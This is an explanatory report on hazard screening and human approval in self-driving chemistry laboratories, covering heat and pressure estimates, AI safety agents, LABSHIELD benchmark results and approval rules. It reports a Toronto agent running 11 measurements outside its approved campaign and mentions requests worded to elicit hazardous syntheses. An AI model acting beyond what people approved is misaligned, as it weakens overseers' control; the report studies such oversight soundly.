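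The result is less reliable than it looks for two reasons. First, the heat of a new reaction is often unknown, and an estimate from similar reactions may be wrong. If the true heat is twice the estimate, the temperature will rise twice as much as predicted. Second, the formula includes only the reaction that someone entered. If the product starts to decompose at 110 °C, the run that was predicted to peak at 118 °C could release much more heat and become far hotter. The software therefore needs to compare the predicted maximum with the temperature at which anything in the mixture decomposes.

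The pressure from any gas the reaction releases needs a separate estimate. Suppose 8 millilitres of the mixture at 0.2 moles per litre sit in a sealed 10-millilitre vessel, and the reaction releases one molecule of gas for each molecule of reactant. This puts 1.6 millimoles of gas in 2 millilitres of free space. At 60 °C, the ideal gas law gives a pressure increase of about 22 bar if none of the gas dissolves. A screen that calculated only the 11 K temperature rise might miss a vessel that is about to burst.

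### Why small volumes are safer

The adiabatic temperature rise does not depend on the mixture's volume, so a drop and a tankful of the same mixture would warm equally if no heat escaped. Small volumes are safer because they lose heat faster for their size and contain less material to cause harm.

A reaction generates heat throughout the liquid but loses it through the surface. If every dimension of the liquid increases tenfold, its volume grows a thousandfold but its surface area only a hundredfold. Each millilitre then has one-tenth as much surface area through which to cool.

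To see how much this matters, take the reaction with an adiabatic rise of 56 K and suppose it releases its heat at a steady rate for 10 minutes. The liquid is a cube, and a bath keeps its surroundings at the starting temperature. The highest temperature rise is

Δ*T*max = Δ*T* × (*τ*/*t*) × (1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*))

where *t* is the 10 minutes and *τ* is the cooling time, in which a warm liquid with no further reaction would lose about 63% of its excess temperature. If each square metre of surface passes 100 watts for every kelvin of difference, the results are as follows.

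| Volume | Surface per millilitre | Cooling time *τ* | Highest temperature rise | Total heat released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millilitre | 6 cm² | 30 seconds | 3 K | 0.1 kJ |
| 1 litre | 0.6 cm² | 5 minutes | 24 K | 100 kJ |
| 1,000 litres | 0.06 cm² | 50 minutes | 50 K | 100,000 kJ |

The mixture is identical in all three rows, but the smallest volume loses most of the heat as the reaction produces it, while the largest keeps almost all of it. Stirrers and cooling coils help remove heat in real reactors, but reactions also speed up as they warm, which makes the larger volumes worse than the table suggests.

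Fast cooling does not protect against a detonation, which is over before the heat can escape, so working on a small scale helps only by limiting how much material explodes. Sigmann (2019), in *Communicating Safety Information*, recounts an accident at Texas Tech University in which student researchers scaled up the synthesis of a potentially explosive compound about a hundredfold. The material detonated and severely and permanently injured a graduate student. The work was not automated, but a self-driving laboratory could lead to the same mistake if people treat a long series of uneventful small runs as proof that the reaction is safe.

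When a reaction is scaled up, the amount of material can increase by more than the volume does, because chemists often raise the concentration too. A well in the dye campaign contained 2 micromoles of starting material. One litre at 1 mole per litre contains 500,000 times as much and would release proportionally more heat. Each approval should therefore have a maximum quantity and concentration, and a larger batch should need a new screen.

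### Agents that check requests and experiments

Chemistry agents have included safety checks since the early systems. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, mentions the safety tools in ChemCrow, one of the first agents to combine a language model with chemistry software, and the bounded interfaces that were Coscientist's only access to laboratory equipment. A safety tool only informs the agent about a hazard, while a bounded interface, like the schema checks in the previous section, restricts what the agent can do.

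According to the survey, a language model may also use such a tool badly because models have difficulty with long plans. It may miss the consequences of an early step or overlook the need for a safety check at a later one. Someone can also word a request so that a model proposes a hazardous synthesis it should have refused. A screen is therefore stronger if it examines the final procedure independently of the conversation that produced it.

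SciGuard, another safety agent, screens users' requests to a language model. According to Nanowerk (2025), it assesses the user's intent and checks the request against safety guidelines, chemical databases and regulations before letting an answer through. For example, it blocks requests for instructions to make a banned compound. This mainly protects against misuse. If an honest chemist's planner proposes too concentrated a mixture, there is no bad intent to detect, so the laboratory would still need to check for heat, gas and equipment hazards. Cloud laboratories, which also have to consider who their customers are, screen for both misuse and physical hazards.

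El Agente Seguro, which Kang and colleagues posted on the preprint server ChemRxiv in June 2026, is an agent for chemical safety. Liu and colleagues propose connecting it to their own system to assess hazards before a person approves the campaign limits. They had not connected it for the dye campaign, so that campaign does not show how well the two work together. An assessment before approval would have to cover every experiment the limits allow, including the most hazardous combination of permitted values, and be repeated whenever someone changed the limits. In the dye campaign, the researcher raised the number of permitted measurements by writing directly to the campaign record because the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign. Changing a concentration limit the same way could bypass the hazard assessment.

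### What AutoLabs checks in its own plans

AutoLabs, the system from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, checks its own plans before showing them to the user. A supervising agent divides the work among five others, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, arrange vials, choose steps such as heating, and write the final procedure (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, *AutoLabs*, 2026). Another agent then reviews the result.

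The developers tried two kinds of review because the model could forget its original instructions during a long conversation. In a guided review, the agent answers specific questions, such as whether the procedure uses the right vial array or combines two additions that should be separate. In an unguided review, it looks for any mistake in the whole procedure. It states whether the steps need changing, explains why and writes a corrected version, then repeats this until it finds no more errors or has done five rounds.

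Panapitiya and colleagues compared 20 configurations of the system on five experiments, from simple calibration samples to timed syntheses across several plates. The configurations differed in the model, the number of agents, the tools and the method of review. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, both now old. Using a reasoning model made the largest difference and reduced errors in chemical amounts by more than 85% on complex tasks. On the difficult multi-plate syntheses, the best configuration had an F1 score above 0.89, where 1 means that a procedure contains all the reference steps and no wrong ones.

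These are substantial improvements in writing correct procedures, and correct amounts matter for safety, but a correct procedure can still be dangerous. One of the five experiments asks for solutions of three lithium salts, including lithium hexafluorophosphate, which can release toxic hydrogen fluoride if it gets wet. A good score for the contents of the vials means that each vial would receive the right amount of salt, but doesn't show whether AutoLabs would have identified the need to keep the hexafluorophosphate dry.

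AutoLabs includes some safety knowledge in the agent's written instructions, such as capping volatile solvents and adding solids before liquids. Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may not always follow these instructions, particularly in long conversations or unusual cases. Ordinary code then translates the procedure into robot commands, and a person verifies the steps before execution. The robot fully executed only two of the five experiments, so most of the evaluation compared written procedures with reference procedures written by people.

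Repeating a self-check also adds limited protection, because the model can make the same error each time. If each review missed half of all errors and the reviews were independent, five of them would together miss only about 3%. But a model that lacks the information that a particular salt reacts with water will probably miss the danger all five times. A lookup in a reliable database or a heat calculation can catch such an error because neither depends on what the model learned in training.

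### Testing models on laboratory hazards

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* presents LabSafety Bench, which tests whether language models can identify hazards, assess risks and predict the consequences of an action. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 3,128 open-ended questions based on 404 laboratory scenarios. The paper concludes that the models tested were far from reliable enough for safe laboratory operation, and warns that their apparent understanding may lead researchers to trust unsafe answers. The test first appeared in 2024, so its early results describe models that developers have since replaced several times.

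*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a later test, adds photographs of a real laboratory, which a robot took at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood with cameras on its head, torso and wrists. The test contains 164 tasks, such as picking up an object or carrying out several steps at different places in the laboratory. Each task has one of four danger levels. The model should carry out a harmless task, take extra care with a low-risk one, stop and alert someone to a moderate hazard such as broken glass or an unsealed reagent, and refuse a task that could cause a severe reaction or serious damage.

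Sun and colleagues tested 33 models on 1,439 multiple-choice questions about the scenes. In a harder test, the models had to identify unsafe objects or conditions, choose the relevant hazards from a set list, rate the danger and write a plan. The table gives results for five of the models and for people with laboratory training. All figures are percentages except the safety score, which averages the measures from the harder test on a scale of 0 to 100.

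| | Multiple-choice questions correct | Safety score | Agreement with experts on hazards | Moderate and high dangers rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0 | 87.3 | 87.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 23.8 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.7 | 51.6 | 22.2 | 14.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 | 30.1 | 26.5 |
| o3 | 78.5 | 48.5 | 22.8 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 21.5 | 28.6 |

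GPT-5.2 had the highest safety score of all the models but still scored more than 33 points below the trained people. The best model on the multiple-choice questions, o3, underestimated nearly half of the more serious dangers. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet got the same share of multiple-choice questions right, but their safety scores differed by almost 10 points. A laboratory that chose a model by its multiple-choice score could therefore choose one with a lower safety score.

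The models did worst at identifying how the objects and conditions in a scene could cause harm. Agreement with the experts is the number of hazards on both lists divided by the number on either list. If an expert names three hazards and a model names two of those plus two others, the agreement is 2/5, or 40%. No model averaged above 30.5%. GPT-5.2 found 60.8% of the experts' hazards on average, but only 26.4% of the hazards it named were on the experts' list, so as a screen it would have missed many dangers and raised many false alarms.

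The models also differed in the direction of their errors, although both were about 69% accurate overall. Across all danger levels, GPT-4o rated the danger too low in 21.3% of cases and too high in 9.8%, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated it too low in 11.5% and too high in 19.1%. A laboratory would normally prefer a hazard screen that overestimates danger more often than it underestimates it, although unnecessary alarms give human reviewers more to read.

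GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet were both better at refusing high-risk tasks than at stopping for moderate hazards. GPT-4o refused 88.1% of the high-risk tasks but stopped and raised an alert in only 42.9% of the moderate-risk ones. The figures for Claude 4 Sonnet were 83.3% and 53.6%. The moderate hazards are closer to everyday laboratory accidents, where the request sounds normal and the danger comes from a cracked flask or an open bottle. The models missed hazards partly because they tended to focus on solid, high-contrast objects and neglect transparent glassware. They did better with sharper images.

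Removing the explicit safety rules from the prompt also made the results substantially worse. A laboratory can easily supply such rules, but a good result with one prompt may not carry over to an agent that uses a different one.

Some of the scores may be too generous. The language model GPT-4o judged whether the plans were safe and feasible, and it gave its own plans an average of 78.4 out of 100. Only 32.9% of those plans matched the human experts' plans. A plan can differ from the experts' plan and still be safe, so the true figure probably lies between the two. GPT-5.2 also helped write the tasks on which it later scored highest, although people reviewed and selected them.

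The newest models in LABSHIELD, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025. The agent that chose samples in the simulated dye campaigns ran on a newer model, Claude Opus 5, but that study did not test its knowledge of hazards. Current models may no longer score 53.7, but their improvement at other tasks is not enough to show that they have caught up with the trained people.

### From a test score to a working screen

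A benchmark of this kind can reveal gaps in the knowledge a model would need to screen experiments. If a model cannot recognise a warning symbol or identify that two reagents react, a laboratory should not rely on it to flag those hazards. A high score is weaker evidence of a model's ability to screen, because answering questions differs from screening experiments in several ways.

A test question alerts the model to possible danger. In LABSHIELD, the model must choose from a list of hazard types. During a campaign, there may be no prompt to consider hazards at all, and the input may lack the important fact, such as what is already in the waste bottle.

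The percentages in LABSHIELD imply that about 70 of its 164 tasks, or 43%, fall into the two most serious danger levels. In a working laboratory, probably only a small fraction of proposals are that dangerous, so a very cautious model could do well on the test and still be impractical because it would stop too much routine work.

Small tests also cannot establish that misses are rare. If a screen catches all *n* dangerous test cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is still about 3/*n*. A perfect result on 70 cases is consistent with missing about one dangerous experiment in 24. To show that a screen misses fewer than one in 1,000, a laboratory would need to test it on about 3,000 dangerous cases without a miss, and those cases would have to resemble the experiments the laboratory's planner proposes.

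A complete screen might perform better than its language model alone, because the database can supply a hazard class that the model misses and the heat calculation does not depend on how the model interprets a scene. It might also perform worse if software misidentifies a substance at the start, since every later check would then examine the wrong one. The most informative test would run the whole screen on real procedures, some with known dangers added, and record which ones it passes, refuses or refers for review. This would not require carrying out any dangerous chemistry, because screening takes place before the equipment starts.

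## Which experiments run without a person's approval?

In an ordinary laboratory, a chemist can usually repeat a familiar reaction or raise its temperature by a few degrees without consulting anyone, but has to talk to a supervisor before trying something new, larger or more dangerous. A self-driving laboratory needs a similar rule for which experiments its planner may run without approval. In the few published accounts, people mostly approve a whole campaign or a plan for many samples, and the equipment then runs the individual experiments without further approval.

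Approving an experiment is different from being present while it runs. A person may approve an experiment that then runs overnight in an empty room, and the presence of someone beside a machine doesn't mean that anyone approved what it is running.

### Prior approval in ordinary laboratories

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates laboratory work with hazardous chemicals under title 29, section 1910.1450 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018). Employers must write a chemical hygiene plan, which sets out the procedures, equipment and working practices that protect their staff, and must review it at least once a year. The plan must also specify when staff need "prior approval" for a piece of laboratory work, which the employer or someone the employer designates can give. The text that FindLaw, a legal publisher, lists as current on 2 January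 2025 has the same clause, and the only later notice on OSHA's *Federal Register* page concerns only paperwork.

Employers therefore need a rule about approval, but they decide what it covers. A laboratory could comply by requiring approval for every new reaction or only for work with explosives. The standard does not mention software or automated equipment, so each laboratory has to decide whether letting a planner choose the experiments needs approval.

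The standard mainly concerns harm from exposure to chemicals. Its definition of a hazardous chemical covers health hazards and gases that can suffocate people, but not flammability or explosiveness. An approval rule that an employer wrote only to satisfy the standard might therefore not cover a reaction that overheats. The standard also exempts uses that cannot expose employees, such as ready-made test kits. A robotic laboratory would probably not qualify, because people still fill the reagent bottles, repair the equipment and take away the waste.

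One provision requires the employer to assume that a by-product is hazardous if the laboratory makes it and its composition is unknown. This settles the question, raised in the previous section, of how software should treat a substance with no hazard record. A hazard screen that passes unknown by-products as harmless would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

An appendix adds recommendations that employers don't have to follow. It advises extra review before anyone scales up a reaction and tells staff not to perform unauthorised experiments. For unattended work, it recommends leaving the lights on, posting signs that name the experiment, its hazards and an emergency contact, and, if possible, having other workers check on it periodically. Some hazards may also call for an alert system. Most of this advice depends on colleagues being nearby. In a laboratory that runs overnight with nobody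 in the building, signs help little, and an alert system has to replace the periodic checks.

### The Molecular Foundry's form

The Molecular Foundry, a nanoscience centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, has a much more specific rule. The roughly 1,000 researchers it assists each year, many of them students, often attempt reactions with little precedent. *Performing Hazard Analyses and Setting Triggers for Reevaluation in Lab-Scale Chemical Reactions* (Mattox, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes the form the centre has used for chemical synthesis since 2016.

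The researcher writes down the intended reaction and its possible by-products, the quantities, the equipment, the hazards of each chemical, the treatment of waste, and what to do if something goes wrong. The form also lists which conditions the researcher may change alone and how far. In the example that Mattox and colleagues give, the researcher may

- heat the sample to between 150 and 250 °C,
- use argon or nitrogen as the inert gas,
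- run the reaction for 10 minutes to 3 hours, and
- use 0.5 to 2.0 grams of sodium borohydride.

Individual runs within these ranges don't need anyone's approval. A plan to go outside them is a "trigger for reevaluation", and the researcher must discuss the hazards with the supervisor again before continuing.

Sodium borohydride shows why the ranges matter. It gives off all its hydrogen by decomposing at 534 °C, so a maximum of 250 °C leaves a wide margin. But it also reacts with water, releasing up to four moles of hydrogen per mole of the solid. Two grams could produce about 5 litres of hydrogen at room temperature and pressure, and 10 grams about 26 litres. A container that can hold the gas from 2 grams might burst with the gas from 10.

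Any increase in scale requires a revised form and a new discussion. Mattox and colleagues explain that a larger reaction may mix more slowly, need a different stirring method or produce gas faster than the equipment can release it. They strongly recommend first running the reaction reliably several times on a small scale.

Substitutions need the same care, even between chemicals with similar functions. Sodium borohydride and lithium aluminium hydride are both reducing agents, but the second is far stronger, and using it instead of the first could cause a violent reaction. In biochemistry, replacing a protein from cow's blood with its human equivalent can introduce a risk of human disease. An optimiser set up to vary the reducing agent or the protein could try either swap unless someone had removed it from the list of options.

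Mattox and colleagues describe the form as a guide for discussion, not a formal work authorisation, but in practice a researcher still needs a staff member's agreement. According to Berkeley Lab's *Safety Forms*, staff suggest changes and controls, then authorise the synthesis. Under the Molecular Foundry's *ISM for Chemical Reactions*, researchers must stop work when the scope changes until someone has evaluated and approved the new conditions.

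The rule works only if researchers notice that they have reached a trigger and are willing to stop. In 2016, a researcher at the University of Hawaii lost an arm when a tank of hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide exploded. Mattox and colleagues report that the researcher had modified the method without a risk assessment and had seen a small ignition the day before. A form might have prompted a discussion at either point, but someone would have had to recognize that the ignition was a reason to fill one out.

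The form also takes time. In Hatt's article for the Foundry, Mattox says that some users object to it at first, but that she later hears from former users who have introduced it in their own laboratories. She also calls the process very effective at preventing accidents. The article has no accident figures from before and after 2016, so this is the judgement of someone who helped introduce the form.

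### How A-Lab runs

A-Lab, also at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic materials by mixing powders and heating them. A robot arm moves the samples between the weighing equipment, the furnaces and the measuring instruments. *AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that coordinates this work. Under the software's control, A-Lab made and measured over 3,500 samples in a year and a half.

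An operator submits an experiment through a web page or sets up a script to submit it. The software checks the formats and values, divides the experiment into tasks, and starts each task when the equipment it needs is free. For instance, it won't put more than eight samples into a furnace that holds eight. In the process Fei and colleagues describe, the software goes directly from checking the experiment to scheduling its tasks, so the operator's main chance to judge the chemistry is when writing the experiment or script. Operators can also follow the work on screen and cancel it. If the robot arm fails or supplies run out, the software prompts a person to help.

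In later work, fixed rules determined the recipes. For *The Precursor Genome* (2026), A-Lab heated pairs of powders to find out how they react. Each mixture contained equal numbers of the two metal ions, and the temperature came from Tammann's rule, which recommends two-thirds of the lower melting point in kelvin. For a lower melting point of 1,000 °C (1,273 K), the rule gives 849 K, or about 576 °C. These rules make review easier because a chemist can work out every recipe before the first run. They don't account for whether two powders could react violently or give off a toxic gas, so someone has to consider that when choosing the pairs.

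*Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) places A-Lab at the highest level on its autonomy scale and describes the lab's scientific loop as entirely independent of human supervision. That may be a fair description of how A-Lab chose and interpreted experiments in its best-known demonstration, but it is misleading about the lab's daily operation, because operators submit and cancel experiments, repair the robot and replace supplies.

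The same paper calls full autonomy a reasonable goal for a laboratory that runs its own equipment, but an unacceptable risk at national facilities with many users, where failures are expensive and experiments vary widely. For those facilities, it recommends the two levels below full autonomy. *Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design* (2025) warns that research facilities may also restrict some chemicals commonly used to make gold nanoparticles, especially in autonomous work. One of them is sodium borohydride, the chemical in the Molecular Foundry's example, so one facility could let a trained visitor with a completed form use it while another prohibits it in autonomous experiments.

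### An agent that builds its own procedures

Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *Self-Building Labs*, describe a 2026 platform whose agent has a much larger role. The agent builds a digital twin of the laboratory, writes software to control the equipment and develops new robot skills. It tests these skills in simulation, then in physical trials that people have approved. In one experiment, the platform made cadmium sulphide quantum dots, tiny light-emitting crystals, in 96 wells. The procedure had 19 robotic stages and included eight hours at 60 °C.

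Researchers set the goals and approved the plans. During the run, the platform relied on software guardrails and sensor feedback. If operating conditions fail, the workflow returns control to the agent, so the agent may be the first to respond to a problem.

Approving such a plan is harder than approving a set of ranges. At the Molecular Foundry, the supervisor can assume that the researcher will use familiar equipment in familiar ways. Here the plan may depend on a robot skill that did not exist the week before, and the reviewer has to judge both the chemistry and the handling. Cadmium compounds can cause cancer, so a spill would matter even at this scale. In the United States, an employer would have to consider extra protection, such as a designated area and a fume hood or glove box.

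It may also be hard to tell afterwards what happened. The temperature record Bai and colleagues published has gaps, which they mark as periods the system did not log. A reviewer could not use it to confirm that the incubator stayed at 60 °C throughout.

### Four platforms compared

The table compares A-Lab and Self-Building Labs with two examples from earlier sections: the flow-chemistry platform that Müller and colleagues describe in *La Agente Óptima*, and the measurement campaign that Liu and colleagues ran at the University of Toronto to find the best oxidant for making a dye.

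| Platform | Who sets the limits | What runs unattended | What needs sign-off | What triggers a new review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | Operators specify the tasks; fixed rules set ratios and temperatures in the 2026 work | Weighing, heating and measurement, unless the software asks for help | An operator or a script submits each experiment, and software checks it | Robot failures and missing supplies bring a person to the equipment, not to the chemistry |
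| Flow chemistry | The operator lists the chemicals, concentrations and search space | Experiments overnight, about one an hour | A technician certifies the positions of the vials | In a related droplet campaign, the operator approved a corrected campaign after a scoring error |
| Toronto measurements | The agent drafts them and the researcher approves them | Choosing, running and interpreting measurements | The campaign, once, with a separate switch for execution | No tested trigger, and no way to amend an approved campaign through the interface |
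| Self-Building Labs | Researchers set goals; who set the guardrails is not reported | Robotic stages; whether anyone was present is not reported | Researchers approve the plans | Not reported |

Three of the 16 cells, all for Self-Building Labs, are marked "Not reported." These entries are based on its project website, a short public summary that accompanies a longer paper, so the laboratory may still have had these safeguards.

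The last column is the weakest for every platform. The Molecular Foundry's form lists in advance the changes that require another discussion of the hazards, but none of the four entries has an equivalent rule. A-Lab calls a person when a machine needs attention, and the droplet campaign returned to its operator because the results had gone wrong.

### The Toronto campaign

The Toronto campaign is the best documented of the four. In their November 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues list every request the software refused during the main campaign and describe several weaknesses of their system.

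The reactions were finished before the agent began its measurements. People pipetted the contents of all 28 wells by hand and left the plate on a shaker for 16 hours. They then added sodium thiosulfate to stop the reactions, filtered each sample and loaded the plate into the instrument. Each measurement normally used 0.2 microlitres of liquid. The agent could waste samples and instrument time, but it had no way to mix chemicals or start a reaction.

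The agent drafted the campaign limits from the researcher's request. These limits specified the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections and the wells the agent could use. Software first checked that the instrument could run the method, and the researcher then saw a card with the proposed limits and buttons to approve or refuse them. After the researcher approved them, the software checked each new request against the limits without requiring further approval.

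A separate switch let the researcher enable or disable the agent's use of the instrument. The agent could not approve its own campaign, measure an unregistered sample, exceed the injection limit or delete records.

**What the software refused.** The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them, or 2.6%. Only one of the 12 enforced a decision that the researcher had yet to make. The agent had tried to run a sample before the researcher turned on the switch, and after the refusal it posted the request for the researcher to consider. The other refusals prevented muddle:

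- three repeated an identical call,
- three concerned a well that was already in the queue,
- two would have created a second campaign for the same experiment,
- two conflicted with another session that was using the instrument, and
- one came when the queue was full.

All 12 occurred within the first 52 minutes. Nine came from checks in the agent's own software and three from a separate service on the computer that controls the instrument. The separate service can catch a request that the agent's own checks have let through.

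No request used an unapproved method, and the agent never exceeded the permitted number of injections, so the campaign did not physically test whether the software would have stopped either violation. Many of the 465 calls only read records or analysed data, so the low refusal rate does not measure safety. None of the checks assessed chemical hazards.

**Measurements outside the campaign.** The agent submitted 31 injections, 20 of them as part of the approved campaign. It had submitted the other 11 one at a time before the researcher approved the campaign limits. The switch that allowed the agent to run campaigns also allowed it to run single samples. These 11 did not count towards the campaign's maximum.

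So more than a third of the agent's measurements took place outside the main approval. They were harmless, and the instrument still accepted only methods on its allow-list. But a researcher who turned on the switch might have wrongly expected the agent to wait for an approved campaign. If a laboratory wants one approval to cover everything the agent does, it has to block other ways of running measurements or count them towards the same limit.

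The researcher's longest silence lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. If each injection had required approval, those 13 requests would have waited until the researcher returned.

This is physical evidence that an agent can measure and interpret samples for a working day without help. It is much weaker evidence about unattended chemistry, because people had already stopped the reactions being sampled, and the 13 injections, at the usual volume, used a total of 2.6 microlitres of liquid.

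The researcher raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30 so that every well would be measured. The interface could not amend an approved campaign, so the researcher edited the campaign record directly, outside the approval step. The agent could not create a second campaign alongside the first because the software did not accept a second set of limits for the same experiment.

The campaign used 20 injections, so the original maximum would have been enough. The agent had already measured some of the wells before the campaign began. The change did no harm, but it showed that someone could alter the limits without the software prompting for approval. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of their design.

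The maximum also affected how the agent searched. In a simulated campaign with 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one only at its 21st injection, instead of at about the seventh. Liu and colleagues ran that version once, so the result may not be typical, but it suggests that a person who approves a high maximum may change how the agent searches as well as how many injections it uses.

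Nobody used the emergency stop or the button that cancels the agent's current turn, and Liu and colleagues did not test a campaign in which a predefined problem pauses the work until a person decides whether to resume. The only evidence for these safeguards is therefore the description of their design. The emergency stop is designed to block new submissions and prevent the agent from resuming, but an injection that has already started would continue.

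### One approval for many experiments

On all four platforms, one decision by a person can cover many experiments. The Toronto approval covered 20 injections, and Bai and colleagues ran 96 wells in one experiment. The flow-chemistry platform completed 23 valid experiments within the search space its operator had supplied, and an A-Lab operator can submit a group of samples together. AutoLabs comes closer to individual approval because a person verifies each procedure before the robot starts, but one procedure may fill several plates.

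Four platforms are too few to establish what self-driving laboratories normally do, and they are not independent. Varinia Bernales and Alán Aspuru-Guzik co-wrote the work on the Toronto measurements, the flow-chemistry platform and Self-Building Labs, so the comparison in effect describes two research communities, one in Toronto and one in Berkeley. Companies may work differently, and groups that publish details of their approval process have probably thought about it more than most.

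Speed explains part of the pattern. If a chemist needed three minutes to read each proposal, reviewing the 120 experiments that PoLARIS completed in 12 hours would take six hours. Night work is another reason, because equipment that needs approval every hour stops when the chemist goes home. These reasons apply more to some labs than others. A-Lab's 3,500 samples in a year and a half amount to about six a day, so one person could read every recipe in less than 20 minutes a day at the same pace, although the samples arrive in batches.

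A single approval is easiest to justify when even the worst experiment within the limits is harmless. Reading each proposal would then protect the scientific results more than the staff. If some permitted combinations are dangerous, the laboratory has to narrow the limits or require approval for those runs. For example, it could let the planner run most experiments freely but refer any that use a toxic gas or come close to a temperature limit to a person, who would then have few enough requests to read each one properly.

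People can also review experiments afterwards. Delley and colleagues describe how VERID, Google's laboratory simulator, lines up the code for each run with video of the equipment and the history of each well, so that a person can see what the robot did at each line. Experts' corrections go back into the system's training data. Such a review can improve later runs, but it can't prevent an accident in the run being reviewed.

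Before a campaign starts, a laboratory can decide which later changes need a new approval. Software can enforce part of this rule more reliably than people can, because it can compare every proposed quantity with the approved one. At the Molecular Foundry, a researcher who wants 3 grams of sodium borohydride has to remember that the approved form lists only 2. But software can respond only to what it measures, so it would not have stopped for the small ignition in Hawaii unless a sensor had detected it and someone had defined ignition as a reason to stop.

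Changes also differ in how much review they need. Suppose the chemist with the 25-run campaign wants to allow 30 runs, each with 8 millilitres of the same mixture. The hazards of a single run stay the same, and she mainly has to check that the waste bottle can hold 240 millilitres instead of 200. If she raises the maximum concentration from 0.5 to 1 mole per litre, the possible temperature rise doubles from about 28 K to 56 K, and somebody should repeat the hazard screen. The interface could allow the first change after a quick confirmation and send the second back for full approval. If it provides no way to request either change, as in Toronto, people will make changes outside it, and the approval record will no longer match what the laboratory runs.

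## Does human sign-off catch dangerous experiments?

No published study appears to have measured how often reviewers in self-driving laboratories catch hazardous proposals. In the Toronto campaign, Liu and colleagues counted the requests that their software refused, but nobody planted a dangerous proposal to test whether the chemists reviewing the plate would notice it. Researchers have measured how well reviewers catch errors in medicine, scientific publishing and programming, where people also check work they did not produce. Those studies provide only indirect evidence, because a chemist reading a procedure has different training and looks for different errors.

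### How much work a screen leaves for people

An invented example shows how good the reviewers would have to be. Suppose the planners in a large laboratory propose 10,000 experiments, 10 of them hazardous. A hazard screen flags 90% of the hazardous experiments and 5% of the safe ones, and people review whatever it flags.

The screen flags 9 of the 10 hazardous experiments and about 500 harmless ones. Reviewers therefore see about 509 flags, of which only about one in 57 is a real hazard. Checking them takes about 42 hours at five minutes each. If reviewers wrongly approve 30% of the 9 flagged hazards, 2.7 will run on average. The screen missed one more, so an average of 3.7 of the 10 hazardous experiments will run.

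With *h* hazardous proposals, a screen that catches a share *s* of them, and reviewers who wrongly pass a share *m* of those it catches, the number that run is

*h* × [1 − *s*(1 − *m*)] = 10 × [1 − 0.9 × 0.7] = 3.7.

The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Flags to review | Reviewing time | Hazardous experiments that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 42 hours | 3.7 of 10 |
| The screen wrongly flags 1%, not 5% | 109 | 9 hours | 3.7 of 10 |
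| The screen catches 99%, not 90% | 509 | 42 hours | 3.1 of 10 |
| Reviewers wrongly pass 10%, not 30% | 509 | 42 hours | 1.9 of 10 |
| Reviewers wrongly pass 70%, not 30% | 509 | 42 hours | 7.3 of 10 |
| 100 proposals are hazardous, not 10 | 585 | 49 hours | 37 of 100 |

Better reviewing helps more here than a better screen, because the reviewers let through 2.7 hazards and the screen only one. Reducing false alarms saves 33 hours but doesn't change the calculated number of missed hazards. In practice, it would probably help reviewers catch more, since they could spend longer on each flag and one in every 12 flags would be a real hazard.

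The laboratory could also refuse everything the screen flags, without human review. Only one hazardous experiment would then run, but the laboratory would lose about 500 harmless ones. Adding reviewers here lets harmless experiments run, but it doesn't make the laboratory safer than the screen alone, because reviewers also pass 2.7 hazardous experiments by mistake. That risk may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a ruined sample, but if it is an explosion, the laboratory should refuse the flagged experiment until someone changes it.

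Reviewers would also rarely see real hazards. PoLARIS, the droplet platform that ran ten experiments an hour, would need about six weeks of continuous operation to complete 10,000. Its reviewers would receive about 12 flags a day and see a real hazard every four or five days. At A-Lab's pace, 10,000 samples would take more than four years, and reviewers would see a real hazard about twice a year.

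### Evidence from other kinds of review

A miss rate of 30% may be optimistic. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials that tested scientific peer reviewers on papers containing known errors. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors, and short training courses helped only modestly. If a laboratory's reviewers did as badly, it would run about 7 of the 10 hazardous experiments in the example. Chemists would probably do better, because a procedure is shorter than a paper and a flag can show them which hazard to look for.

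The software may also fail to flag a dangerous experiment, or even label it as safe. People who work with a usually reliable system tend to monitor it less carefully, which psychologists call automation complacency. Automation bias is a closely related tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, but a study of radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues gives some of the clearest figures. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how the study worked.

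Twenty-seven radiologists each rated 50 mammograms, with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
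| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so the study measured how people respond to advice they think comes from AI. Its figures may not apply to a real product, and are even less likely to apply to chemistry. Still, they suggest that a laboratory should be cautious about showing reviewers a label such as "no hazard found" before they have formed their own opinion.

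If 55 of every 56 flags are false, reviewers may also make the opposite error and learn to dismiss them. The mammogram study cannot show how often that would happen, because it tested reactions to wrong advice, not to repeated false alarms.

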